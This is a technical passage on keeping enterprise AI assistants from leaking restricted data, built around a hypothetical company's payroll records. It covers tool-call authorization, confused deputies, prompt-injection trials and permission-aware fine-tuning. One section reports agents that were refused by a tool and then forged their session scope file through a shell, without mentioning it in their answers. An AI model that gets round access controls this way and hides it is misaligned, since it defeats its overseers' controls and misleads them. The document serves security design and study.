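The fault still matters to a company that uses labels to cover up bad permissions. Suppose Hollin had left the payroll copy in the all-staff folder and relied on a "Confidential" label to keep Copilot from quoting it. If a similar fault ever affected shared files, Ines could get the salaries at once, because E(Ines) already included them. Harry Mylonas, a cloud governance architect quoted by The Stack, argues that executives treat a label as if it discharged their duty of care, although the label depends on the provider's most recent code. That seems fair when a label is the only protection. If the file had also had a correct ACL, Ines would still have been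 refused when the label failed.

### Repair the permissions first, or watch the assistant

Specialists disagree about how much a company should clean up its files and permissions before it switches an assistant on. Barradell-Johns gives priority to keeping sensitive information out of SharePoint where possible and setting proper access controls on the rest. Syskit's chief executive, Toni Frankola, likewise calls the review of permissions the deciding factor in whether an AI rollout is safe. Bargury compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to Whac-a-Mole. He would assume that agents will find such data, and concentrate on detecting this and reacting fast. Frankola and Bargury each recommend roughly what their own company sells.

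Bargury is right that a clean-up never ends. Employees create files and sharing links every day. If most companies need a day or longer to report who can access what, as 55% told Syskit, a review will be out of date before it is finished. His argument also applies to agents that work on a user's own computer and reach data outside the document store, where repairing SharePoint's permissions would not help.

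Monitoring has a serious weakness against Ines, however. When she reads the payroll copy, the log records a permitted user opening a permitted file. An alert would need some other sign that the file was sensitive, and anyone who knew it was sensitive could have corrected its ACL. The alert would also come after she had seen the salaries, too late for Hollin to prevent any of the loss.

Hollin can also use the two approaches for different files. It probably knows where most of its payroll, legal and redundancy documents are supposed to be, so it can correct those permissions before launch and use the assistant to search the index for stray copies. If a site needs more time, Restricted Content Discovery can hide it from Copilot, although this also hides it from Ruth's assistant, and Ines can still open its files through an old link. Monitoring makes more sense for the several hundred thousand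 remaining files, because no one can say in advance which ones somebody shared by mistake.

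## Tool calls: chosen identifiers and borrowed authority

Hollin keeps pay data in the personnel database as well as in the salary file, and the assistant reaches the database through tool calls. A document search ranks passages by how close they are to a question, but a tool call specifies which record to fetch, and the model writes that identifier. Ines can therefore try to get the model to put Ruth's employee number into a lookup meant for Ines's own record. She can also look for a tool that runs on someone else's login and returns salaries without her supplying an employee number.

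### An employee number that nobody checks

As in the leave lookup, a tool that runs under a service account will return Ruth's record if the model supplies her employee number and no component checks whether Ines is allowed to see that record.

This fault is older than language models. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists it as CWE-639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key, and developers also call it an insecure direct object reference (IDOR) or broken object-level authorization. *AuthProbe* (2026), which describes a testing tool for recruitment software, assumes an attacker in Ines's position, someone with a valid session who requests an object they aren't entitled to access.

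In an ordinary web application, Ines would have to change the employee number in a request. With an assistant, she can ask in plain language, and if the assistant also has a staff directory tool, the model can look up Ruth's number from her name. Replacing employee numbers with long random ones would therefore protect Hollin less than it would protect a conventional website.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a documented case in which a shop's public chatbot took an order number from the conversation and passed it to a lookup function, which returned the order without checking who owned it. Order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so people could guess them, and nothing limited the number of guesses. The chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses, sometimes for several orders at once. These attackers were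 outsiders, and the lookup had no information about who was asking. Hollin's server has Ines's identity, but this helps only if the lookup uses it.

A check can also exist and still fail. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), a study of access-control faults in web applications, sets four conditions for a check on a record that the request selects. The check must come before the access takes effect, on every path through the code. The failures below are the ones each condition would rule out at Hollin.

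| The check must | A check at Hollin that fails |
|---|---|
| Act for the authenticated caller | It asks whether the assistant's service account may read the record |
| Concern the record accessed | It tests the employee number in one argument, but the query uses another |
| End the request when it fails | It writes a warning to the log and returns the record anyway |
| Be strong enough for the operation | It confirms that Ines may see Ruth's directory entry, then returns her whole personnel row |

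Related tools may also apply different permission checks. *AuthProbe* looks for services that list only the objects a person may see but return any object if the person supplies its identifier. Hollin would have this fault if its "list my team" tool checked the user's permissions but its personnel lookup did not. A developer who tested only the list tool would conclude that the permissions worked.

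### An agent that runs on its owner's login

Suppose Ruth is tired of answering the same questions about payslips, so she builds a small agent, connects it to the payroll table with her own login and shares it with all staff. It tells her colleague Ines when payday is, as intended. It can also read everyone's salary, because it queries the database with Ruth's credential no matter who is asking.

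Microsoft (2026) lists this among ten common faults in agents made with Copilot Studio, its product for building agents with little programming. When a tool uses the credentials of the person who built the agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker, every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions. Makers often choose this for convenience while testing and then publish the agent unchanged. A published agent that nobody uses still accepts calls, so others could use Ruth's permissions through her agent long after she had forgotten about it.

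It is hard to say which credentials such a tool uses by default. In one post, Microsoft says that Copilot Studio sets tools to use the end user's credentials and warns a maker who changes this, but also that maker authentication is the default for certain tools. According to Microsoft's product documentation, both kinds are enabled by default, so a maker may choose either. These statements can be reconciled, but Hollin shouldn't assume that an agent built by its staff runs with the access rights of the person using it.

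An administrator can forbid maker credentials for a whole group of agents. Every tool in those agents then requires the user to sign in, and Ines gets only what her own account can read. According to Microsoft, the change takes effect immediately and breaks agents that run on a schedule or in the background, because no user is present to sign in. If Ruth had an agent that prepared a payroll summary every Monday, it would stop working. Hollin could run such an agent under a service account with narrow rights and prevent other staff from using it. In July, Microsoft (2026) listed a further control as in development, which would stop makers from sharing agents that rely on the makers' own credentials.

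This failure also shows a gap in the advice to use delegated tokens. Ruth's agent may well hold a delegated token, but the token carries Ruth's authority. Dantuluri and Sundi require that the authority used at every step trace back cryptographically to a human who granted it. Ruth's agent meets a literal reading of that requirement, because Ruth did grant the authority. For scope confinement, the chain has to lead back to the person making the request.

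### The condition that both failures meet

Siu and colleagues write permissions as a set R of pairs, where (x, t) ∈ R means that x may access t. An agent that accesses a target t for an authenticated user is a confused deputy when

$$(\text{user}, t) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (\text{agent}, t) \in R$$

These match the first two of Gallo's four conditions. At Hollin the two failures fill in the formula like this:

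| | Unchecked employee number | Borrowed login |
|---|---|---|
| The call | Personnel lookup with Ruth's number | Payroll agent's salary report, with no arguments |
| Target t | Ruth's row in the personnel database | The payroll table |
| (Ines, t) ∈ R? | No, she may read only her own row | No, only payroll may read it |
| (agent, t) ∈ R? | Yes, through the service account | Yes, through Ruth's login |
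| The missing step | Compare the number with Ines's rights | Run the report on Ines's rights |

The "agent" in the formula has to include the credential behind the tool, since the model itself has no access rights. If the tool uses a delegated token for Ines, it can read only what she can, so the second condition fails. An unchecked number is therefore dangerous only when the login behind the tool can read more than the user can. Borrowed authority can expose restricted data even when the tool call contains no number, so checking arguments won't catch it.

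In both columns the user is authenticated, the tool has a legitimate purpose and the call is well formed. Surapani and colleagues argue that the system has to check whether the right principal, meaning the person or program whose authority counts, has authorized this particular action, not just whether the agent holds a credential.

Baig and colleagues think the deputy could not learn to make that check itself. They call an LLM with wide rights a "stochastic deputy". It chooses which of its rights to use, can choose differently on the same input, and receives instructions and data through one channel. They say the single channel defeats the classical remedy of giving the deputy an unforgeable reference to the resource. That seems right for a deputy that must choose among several credentials. It is less convincing when the host holds only Ines's token, because the deputy then has no wider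 right to use by mistake.

### A correct check and 373 trials

Baig and colleagues also tested a tool that does check the identifier. Many services that keep several customers' data in one database let the calling program specify the customer, then verify that the user may see that customer's data. This works well when the caller is ordinary software, because its code determines which customer it specifies. An LLM chooses the customer based on its context, where anyone's text may influence the choice.

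The test user worked for a hotel group and had rights to three hotels, but the current task concerned only one. An agent received a hotel operations task and a tool for looking up reservations. The tool server held the only database credentials. The researchers compared three versions:

- **Hotel parameter.** The agent names a hotel, and the server returns its reservations if the user is entitled to them.
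- **No parameter.** The tool has no argument for a hotel, and the server takes the hotel from the session.
- **Parameter plus rule.** The first version, with a standing instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data, whoever asks for it.

The study covered 373 trials on eight model configurations from five providers. Some agents reached the tools through a command line and others through the Model Context Protocol. In a separate comparison, the server made the same decision by either route in all 27 cases. A trial counted as a leak if the tool server's log showed a row from a hotel other than the one in the task, regardless of what the agent reported.

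In 130 of the trials, the request contained a plausible pretext, an ordinary-sounding wish to compare the hotel with another one. These are the leaks:

| Model | Hotel parameter | No parameter | Parameter plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | not tested |
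| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| All | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

With the parameter, the agents attempted 26 reads of another hotel's data, and the server allowed every one. All 15 trials without a leak came from the three GPT-5.6 models, which declined the request. Several of the agents that went ahead noted that the request might not be authorized. One said that a successful tool call did not prove authorization and asked the user to confirm, but still included the other hotel's figures.

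Without the parameter, the tool never accepted a call for another hotel, though at least 24 of the 56 agents tried to make one. The true number may be higher, because agents using the Model Context Protocol could not express such a request, so the log would not show an attempt. The twelve leaks in that column came from agents that bypassed the tool.

The zero for the prompt rule is weaker than it looks. The GPT-5.6 models declined the pretext without the rule, so their 15 trials can't show that the rule did anything. The evidence for it comes from Claude, which went from 18 leaks in 18 trials to none. When a test of *n* trials finds no leaks, the interval that Baig and colleagues use puts the upper limit on the true rate at

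$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

This gives 10% for all 33 trials and about 18% for Claude's 18 alone. The experiment did not test the pretext with the rule in place on GPT-5.4 mini or Gemini, the models that complied most readily with other manipulations.

Those other manipulations were cruder. One put a false system directive in the user's message, and another hid an instruction in a guest's note that the tool returned. With the hotel parameter, they produced 46 leaks in 132 trials. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini each obeyed the false directive in all 18 trials. The guest note made Gemini leak in nine of 18 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in none. Claude and the GPT-5.6 models resisted both.

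Baig and colleagues also report no leaks in 108 trials that used these cruder attacks against the other two versions, and they attribute this to the interface. However, those trials covered only Claude and the GPT-5.6 models, which had resisted the same attacks when the parameter was present. The tool without a hotel argument would have rejected a request for another hotel in any case, but these trials were a weak test of it.

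### More than the task needs, or more than the user may read

The test user was entitled to all three hotels, so none of the 26 reads returned anything this person was not allowed to see. The experiment measures access beyond what the task required, and its results are not breaches of scope confinement. The check in the first version was designed to refuse any hotel the agent named outside the user's entitlement.

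Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define the first kind of excess. Let T_q be the smallest set of actions that fulfils request *q*. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes an action τ with

$$\tau \notin T_q$$

By this definition, reading a second hotel for a task about the first is an escalation, at least if we take the original task as the request. But suppose Ines asks for Ruth's salary and the assistant looks it up. The lookup is exactly what her request requires, so it belongs to T_q. Read literally, the definition does not count it as an escalation, because the definition does not refer to E(Ines). A company that only looked for actions outside the task could miss the most direct version of Ines's attack.

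Hollin can still learn something about Ines from the experiment. In most of the pretext trials with the parameter, the model passed on the identifier that the user had suggested, and only the server's check could stop the call from returning restricted data. In a personnel lookup with no such check, many of the same calls would probably have returned forbidden records. The results apply more directly to Ruth, who may read every salary but is usually working on one person's pay. If a planted instruction steers her assistant, a check against her entitlement will still allow it to retrieve any salary.

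### Agents that changed their own scope

The twelve leaks without a parameter had a different cause. In the test setup, the server read the permitted hotel from an unsigned, plain-text session file. Some agents had a shell, which let them run commands and edit files on the machine. After the tool refused them, eleven Gemini agents and one GPT-5.4 mini agent used the shell to make the other hotel the permitted one, then called the tool again. Seven edited the session file they had been given, and five wrote a new one elsewhere. None of the twelve mentioned this in its answer.

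Several Claude agents considered the same step and declined. One wrote that it would be "circumventing the control rather than working within it". A few agents in other trials used a neighbouring trial's session file, which also put the wrong trial's name in the log.

An agent needs some way to edit the file, but having one does not mean it will. Baig and colleagues first thought the shell explained the difference between the models, because no agent without one had forged a scope. They then ran Claude on the version without the parameter, 15 times with only the tools and 15 times with a shell as well, and it forged nothing in either set. A company can remove the shell, whereas the model's tendency to use it may change with the next release.

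The hotel company's real system blocks this route by carrying the scope in a signed token. Hollin needs the same protection because if Ines runs an assistant on her own laptop and it keeps her scope in an ordinary file, she can edit that file. This attack is simpler because it doesn't require a model to misbehave. In the experiment, the test user still had rights to the other hotel. A server that accepted the scope in the file without checking it might also accept one far outside E(Ines), though Baig and colleagues did not test that.

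### Colleagues' records that arrive through a join

Ines can receive someone else's record without naming anyone. A join is a database operation that combines rows from two tables. Suppose Hollin's leave tool shows who is covering for an absent employee, and builds its answer from

```
FROM leave l
LEFT JOIN personnel p ON p.employee_no = l.cover_no
```

The server filters the leave table to Ines's own rows but does not filter the personnel table. If the tool selects every column, the answer includes the covering colleague's salary. Every argument in the tool call is correct, and removing the employee number from the tool would not prevent this.

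Two relationships in the hotel database start from the same table, but one crossed between hotels in 15.72% of rows and the other in only 0.0014%. Baig and colleagues conclude that nobody can estimate the risk from table names or traffic, so a company has to measure each relationship. They calculated these shares without running the leaking query or extracting guests' records.

Hollin should expect much higher shares because its rights to personnel records differ from one person to the next, whereas hotels in one group have some guests in common. Nearly every link from Ines's record to a manager or a covering colleague leads outside E(Ines).

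The hotel system handles this by making developers declare each join, which they used to write as free text. The module that builds the query rejects tables that are not on an approved list, adds a condition that the joined row belongs to the same hotel, and logs the joined table. Previously, a join could read guests' details without a filter, and the log would not show it because it named only the first table.

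Such a condition would be too strict for Hollin, because if both rows had to belong to Ines, she could never see who was covering for her. Hollin could instead join the leave table to a staff directory that every employee may read and that contains only names and work telephone numbers. The tool could then not read the salary column.

### What three agent toolkits check by default

Developers usually rely on a framework for the code that turns a model's output into a tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, published in June 2026, audits the public source code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. It finds that, by default, none of the three checks a call's argument values against a policy before the tool runs.

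LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. They commonly check the form of those arguments, such as whether an employee number is a number. Developers can add a human approval step, but the frameworks don't require one. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists. If the tool is missing, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but not to a security log. The Stripe toolkit limits which kinds of action are available and relies on the scope of the payment key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount and customer that the model supplies. The audit did not cover any checks that Stripe's remote servers may make.

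The audit calls the existing controls capability gates, because they decide which tools an agent has. Hollin might give the assistant the personnel lookup because everyone needs to see their own leave. The gate then allows the tool for Ines but does not check which employee number the call contains.

A demonstration confirms the gap for LangChain. Given a fixed model output containing a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, the framework's normal path made the change in a simulated payment system. A companion test reproduced the result in LlamaIndex. LangGraph also lacks the control Dantuluri and Sundi looked for over whose rights a call uses, so a developer who builds on LangGraph has to add both checks.

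The attacker in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* plants text to cause a payment or some other change, whereas Ines types to the assistant directly and wants to read restricted data. The paper's central finding still applies to her, because the frameworks handle a call the same way whatever led the model to write it, and a lookup goes through the same code as a payment. In the audit's sweep of 27 models, the cheaper models attempted a forbidden call in 60% of trials on average and the flagship models in 19%. Those rates do not apply to Ines, because the trials measured reactions to planted text, and her question can look like an ordinary request with nothing in it to trigger a refusal.

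The proposed remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and the tools. It allows a call only if:

1. the policy lists the tool;
2. each restricted argument has a permitted value;
3. any sum of money is a valid number within a limit;
4. an action that needs protection against accidental repetition carries a trusted key for that purpose.

ScopeGate refuses the call in every other case, including when there is an error in the program. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. In another test, a model received the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused all 29 of its forbidden calls. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a small control test. The author built ScopeGate and describes these results as limited to the attacks tried. An earlier prototype accepted a payment whose amount was "NaN" ("not a number") because its comparison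 with the limit did not fail as intended.

Hollin could not use the second rule as it stands. In the payment example, the list of permitted accounts is the same for every conversation. With employee numbers, a common list would have to contain everyone for Ruth's sake, and would then let Ines read Ruth's record. The list has to depend on the user, so that a call with employee number *e* passes only if

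$$\text{record}(e) \in E(u)$$

where the server takes u from the verified session. ScopeGate's requirement that no part of the policy may come from the model's output applies here too. If the model could state u or add a number to the list, Ines would only need to influence one more piece of text.

### Delegated tokens, removed parameters and policy checks

| Remedy | Unchecked employee number | Borrowed login | Excess over the task | Main cost |
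|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated token for the person asking | Stops it if the database applies each user's rights row by row | Stops it if the tool holds no other credential | No effect within the user's rights | Background jobs need another arrangement |
| No identifier in the tool | Stops it if the scope comes from a protected source | No effect on a tool that returns everyone's data | Helps if the server fixes the scope to the task | Staff who handle other people's records need a separate tool |
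| Policy check on every call | Stops it if the rule depends on the user | Can deny the tool, but does not inspect what it returns | Helps only if the policy describes the task | Someone must write rules for every tool |

Delegated tokens address most of the problem because they remove the wider access that a confused deputy needs. They still depend on the service that receives them. A token may show only that Ines can use the personnel service, which must then determine which rows she may read. If the service skips that check and queries the database with its own wide login, it becomes the confused deputy instead of the assistant.

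Removing the identifier works for the questions most employees ask. A tool that returns "my leave" doesn't need the model to supply an employee number, because the server can take it from Ines's session. Ruth, however, needs to choose between people. For cases like hers, Baig and colleagues use a first tool that lists only what the user is entitled to, then validate the user's selection on the server. This brings back an identifier that has to be checked. It also brings back the weakness from the experiment, since checking Ruth's rights doesn't establish which colleague she meant to look up.

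A policy check could narrow that further by comparing each call with the task, but someone or something has to define the task. *ToolFence* (2026) uses a second model as a judge, which receives one proposed call at a time with the authenticated user's request and decides whether the request calls for that action. The judge can also receive labels that show whether each argument came from the user, a tool or the model, and it denies the call when uncertain. This could catch a salary lookup that Ruth never asked for. It is poorly suited to Ines's case, because she did ask for the call. The judge's input would have to include her entitlement, and an ordinary program with the same information could make the comparison without the risk of model error.

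For the personnel database, Hollin would do best to run each call with the requester's own rights and have the database apply them to every row, including rows reached through a join. It can then leave employee numbers out of the self-service tools and add policy checks to the few tools that must keep a service account. Using the requester's rights matters most for a tool that lets the model write its own database queries, because there is no single identifier to remove and a policy program would have to analyse every query the model might write to determine which rows it would return.

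## Leaks through trained weights, shared memory and inference

Ines could learn a colleague's salary even if no search or database query returned a forbidden record to her. Hollin might have trained the model on the salary, or saved an answer containing it that the assistant wrote for Ruth. Ines might also work out the salary from figures she is allowed to read. Scope confinement applies to the records that calls return, so it doesn't cover a fact that comes from the model's weights or from arithmetic.

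### A model trained on everyone's documents

Suppose Hollin fine-tunes the assistant's model on its own documents so that its answers use the company's terms and templates. If the training set includes the salary file and HR letters, some of their content ends up in the weights, which the assistant uses to answer every employee. When Ines asks about pay, the model may answer from what it learned in training, so the permission filter has no document to remove.

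*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes this case with an employee outside HR who learns the company's compensation policies from a fine-tuned model. It cites earlier experiments in which models repeated training text word for word, and repeated more of it as models and training sets grew. It adds that a model can reveal a policy by paraphrasing it, even if it has not memorised any of the policy's sentences.

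Their rule is that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if that person may read every document in its training set. If D_M is the set of company documents that went into model M, then

$$u \text{ may use } M \ \Rightarrow\ D_M \subseteq E(u)$$

Even if Ines extracted the whole training set, she would get only documents she could already open, so the rule does not depend on how much the model memorised or how cleverly someone questions it. The rule works only if the model contained no company secrets before fine-tuning.

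### Four documents and three people

Omar works out sales commission at Hollin. He belongs to the payroll group and can also open the sales team's customer list.

| Document | Ines | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | yes | yes | yes |
| Price list | yes | yes | yes |
| Customer list | yes | no | yes |
| Salary file | no | yes | yes |

We can draw these permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, people on the other, and a line wherever a person may read a document. This graph has ten lines. A biclique is a group of documents and a group of people in which a line joins every person to every document. We can give those people a model trained on those documents without breaking the rule. If one line were missing, someone could use a model trained on a document they may not read.

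| Training documents | Who may use the model | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook, price list | Ines, Ruth, Omar | 6 |
| Handbook, price list, customer list | Ines, Omar | 6 |
| Handbook, price list, salary file | Ruth, Omar | 6 |
| All four | Omar | 4 |

In this example, Hollin can cover more documents or serve more people, but not both. If an administrator names the people, the training set is every document they may all read. Otherwise, Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the biclique with the most lines. Three bicliques tie here, so Hollin would still have to choose between a general model, a sales model and a payroll model.

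Finding the largest biclique is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Bhatt and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Take the people on each distinct ACL as a candidate group.
2. Collect every document that the whole group may read.
3. Add anyone else who may read all of those documents.
4. Discard candidates with too few people or documents, and keep the one with the largest product of the two.

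Hollin's three distinct ACLs produce the first three rows of the table, but not the fourth, because no document lists Omar alone. The shortcut always finds the largest biclique if one of the ACLs exactly matches that biclique's group of people, which is likely in a company where a few groups control access to most documents. Microsoft offers a version of it in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's documents. The paper gives no figures on how much useful material a typical company would have to leave out.

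The graph can use groups instead of individual people, but Hollin would then have to work out which groups contain others. The handbook's ACL lists only "all staff", so a program that compared names literally would wrongly list the handbook as unreadable by sales support.

Wrong permissions do more lasting damage in training than in search. While the payroll copy sits in the all-staff folder, the rule allows it into the training data for a model that everyone may use. If HR later restricts the folder, a search index can pick up the change, but the salaries stay in the model's weights. Hollin would have to withdraw the model from everyone outside payroll until it had trained a new one. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that permissions change and can be wrong, but leave both problems to future work.

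### Why filters and differential privacy promise less

If a company trains a model on all its documents and scans the answers for secrets, the filter can recognise the format of a bank account number, but it can't tell whether "£41,300" came from the price list or the salary file. As Bhatt and colleagues point out, the filter would need to trace each answer back to the training documents behind it and check whether the user is allowed to see them. In a simulation by Balashov and colleagues, a second model trained to spot sensitive content flagged 88% of the restricted tokens in the answers, and the 12% it missed could easily include a salary.

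Differential privacy is a stronger proposal because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It adds noise during training so that the result depends very little on any one record. Let X and X′ be training sets that differ in one record, A the training procedure and O any set of models it might produce. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

$$\Pr[A(X) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(X') \in O]$$

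A small ε gives strong protection but usually makes the model less useful. Even then, the formula allows some leakage, whereas the access rule allows none from documents the user is not permitted to read.

Company secrets also tend to appear in more than one record. If forty emails mention the same pay dispute, the guarantee has to cover training sets that differ in all forty, and the factor grows from e^ε to e^(40ε). With ε at 0.1, it is about 1.1 for one email but about 55 for forty. The model won't necessarily reveal the dispute, but the guarantee no longer limits that risk much. Hollin could choose a far smaller ε to compensate, but the model would then learn very little from its documents. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, cite earlier work that found this approach impractical for whole collections of documents on one sensitive topic.

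Balashov and colleagues tried differential privacy on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, with ε set to 3 for each document. They then ran a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a given text was in the training set. The attack's precision fell from 90% to about 50%, no better than chance. The private model also gave vague answers to people who were entitled to precise ones. This suggests that differential privacy can defeat one kind of attack on single documents, but that payroll staff would notice the vaguer answers.

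### A separate adapter for each set of permissions

The biclique rule forces a choice because it treats the model as a single block. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged, and the server can switch it on or off for each request. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, train one adapter for each permission domain, a set of documents that require identical credentials. If S_u is the set of domains that user u may read, the server answers with the original model and only the weights

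$$W_{S_u} = \bigcup_{s \in S_u} W_s$$

where W_s is the adapter trained on domain s. The four documents have three distinct ACLs, so Hollin would need a general adapter, a sales adapter and a payroll adapter. Ines would get the first two, Ruth the general and payroll ones, and Omar all three. Hollin would leave out no document and exclude no one, and the weights trained on the salary file would play no part in Ines's answers.

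Combining adapters is the hard part. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways:

- **Averaging** runs all the permitted adapters and averages their activations. They interfere with one another so badly that the results collapse beyond two domains.
- **Merging** combines the weights of the permitted adapters in advance. It copes better with several domains but still loses quality as the number grows.
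- **Joint training** trains a fresh adapter on each combination of domains that some user has. It works best and costs the most.

To check the separation, they measured how much accuracy on a domain's own questions changed when they activated the adapter for a different domain instead. These are the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B when a user has two domains, counting only answers that matched word for word:

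| Dataset | Averaging | Merging | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The researchers attribute small gaps, such as the one of 0.03, mainly to interference, which leaves even the right combination of adapters with little of what it learned. A small gap therefore doesn't have to mean that the wrong adapter holds almost as much information as the right one. Interference makes Ruth's answers worse, but it doesn't give Ines the salary file.

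Jayaraman and colleagues also had an auditor try to tell one domain's training text from another's by how the model responded. For users with access to one domain, the auditor's score (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was between 0.93 and 1.00. They take this as evidence that each adapter holds its own domain's data and little of the others'. *PermDoRA* (2026), which tests a related design, reports an average of only 0.65 on three SimpleQA domains, so the separation between domains seems to depend a good deal on the adapter's design.

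None of these scores measures an attack by someone in Ines's position. The main reason to trust the method is that its design keeps forbidden weights out of the calculation, and the tests mostly check that the code follows that design. The datasets (five in the version that Jayaraman and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference) also use subject areas in place of real company permissions.

Joint training could take a lot of compute, because *n* domains have up to 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten domains. But Hollin needs only the combinations that some employee has. In the example, it needs three adapters, each trained on data that includes the handbook and price list. Personnel records don't suit this method well, because each employee's own record would be a separate domain. The personnel database can filter those rows without any training.

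Zhang and colleagues object that nobody can cleanly separate restricted knowledge from a model's general abilities without damaging the model. This is a good argument against dividing up a model that has already learned everything, but a weaker one against using adapters that were each trained on separate data.

#### Choosing the adapter

The server must choose Ines's adapters from her verified session for Jayaraman and colleagues' proof to apply. They assume that a surrounding system authenticates users and that users can't tamper with their credentials.

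*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes LOCKET, a system that selects an adapter when the input contains the right key. Its demonstration puts keys in the user's prompt. If Hollin did the same, a colleague could pass Ines the payroll key, or she could find it in a shared document. To prevent this, the server would have to insert the key itself and remove any that a user typed. The paper lists hardening adapter selection against adaptive attackers as future work. It also notes that LOCKET controls which adapter answers but not what that adapter has learned. A salary letter filed with the sales documents would therefore reach everyone with the sales adapter.

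*SecureGate* (2026) reports results for a similar design, which has one adapter that may reveal personal details and another meant to hide them. On a dataset of court cases, an attacker with valid credentials inferred the hidden details 20% of the time, compared with 2.44% without a valid key. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who tried enough different details would get some right. The rate alone doesn't show whether those successes come from leaked training data or lucky guesses, and the difference matters a lot for Hollin.

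#### Learning from documents without repeating them

Training each adapter only on permitted documents can leave it with too little to learn from. Segal and colleagues found that separate models for each access level lost a lot of quality. They give the example of a model that has to write company emails but was trained on only one department's emails. Their alternative, DOMBA, trains two models on different halves of the access levels and uses both to choose each word of an answer.

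For each possible next word, the system works out how strongly each model favours it over a typical word. Call these values x and y. One way to combine them is the harmonic mean:

$$f(x,y) = \frac{2xy}{x+y}$$

Suppose the model trained on payroll's documents gives Ruth's salary a high value as the next word, x = 50, and the other model, which was not trained on it, gives y = 0.5. The harmonic mean is about 1, whereas an ordinary average would be about 25. A phrase that both models learned, such as Hollin's usual way of closing a letter, keeps a high value. For users entitled to payroll's documents, the system also trains the second model on them, so that both models have learned the salary.

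Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined model can favour a secret that only one of the two models learned. The limit makes such a secret unlikely to appear, which is a weaker guarantee than keeping its weights out of the calculation. It also fails if both halves contain the secret. Ruth's salary might be in both the payroll file and a finance budget, so Hollin would have to know which departments hold the same secrets and keep them in the same half. This would be difficult, because Hollin already has trouble listing who can open its files.

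### Answers and notes saved for someone else

Running a language model costs money, so an assistant may save finished answers in an answer cache and reuse them when someone asks the same thing. The assistant files each answer under a key. If the key is just the text of the question, two people who ask the same question share an answer.

Suppose Ruth asks for the average bonus in sales support. The assistant queries the personnel database with her rights and caches the answer. An hour later Ines asks the same question, and the host returns Ruth's answer without running a search, permission filter or database query. The server identified both users correctly but didn't use their identities when it reused the answer. The database log has no record of Ines's request because the host didn't query the database for it. Some caches also match questions by meaning, so Ines could get Ruth's answer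 even if she worded the question differently.

Including the user's identity in the cache key prevents this, but the cache then helps only people who repeat their own questions. Using the user's groups instead would let everyone in sales support share answers about the handbook. However, it could show one person another's answer to "How many days of leave do I have?", because colleagues in the same groups have different leave records.

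Hollin could also store a list of sources with each answer *y* and return it to user *u* only if

$$\text{Sources}(y) \subseteq E_{\text{now}}(u)$$

where E_now(u) is what the user may read at that moment. This check also works after someone loses access to a document. It still needs the identity in the key for personal questions, though. Ruth may read Ines's record, so without it she could ask about her own leave and get Ines's balance. And if the host can't list every source, it should treat the answer as missing from the cache and generate a new one.

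Shared memory needs the same care, so a note about a pay dispute should carry a list of permitted readers, and the host should check the list before passing the note to the model. In the *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* experiment, such filters kept every forbidden item out of the model's input. However, the experiment used prepared data and doesn't show how often companies forget to apply the filter.

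The host also has to decide who may read a note that has no source document, such as one saved when Ruth types that a colleague is leaving. The safe default is to let only Ruth read it. Some memory systems later condense old notes into shorter ones. As with summaries of documents, only people who could read every original may read the result.

#### Reused computation

Many model servers also save the intermediate calculations for the beginning of an input and reuse them when another input begins with exactly the same text. This saves time, so an unusually quick reply can hint that someone has recently sent the same text. If the reuse works correctly, it doesn't put Ruth's words into Ines's answer. Moia and colleagues include this timing difference in their list of side channels.

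The risk to the salary file seems small, since Ines would have to guess a passage almost exactly before she could test it. She could more easily confirm a short, predictable request, such as a standard form containing one employee's name. Hollin can let all users share the saved work for the system prompt, which is the same for all staff, and keep the saved work for everything after it separate for each user.

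### Salaries that Ines can work out

Suppose Hollin lets all staff see each department's total annual pay. In March, five people in sales support earn £172,000 between them. A sixth joins in April, and the total rises to £203,500. If nobody else's pay changed, the new colleague earns

$$203{,}500 - 172{,}000 = £31{,}500$$

Both totals are in E(Ines), and neither reveals a salary by itself. A rule against totals for fewer than five people wouldn't block either one, because the March total covers five people and the April total covers six. Ines could have made this calculation before Hollin had an assistant, but now she can ask one question and have the assistant find both totals, identify who joined, and subtract.

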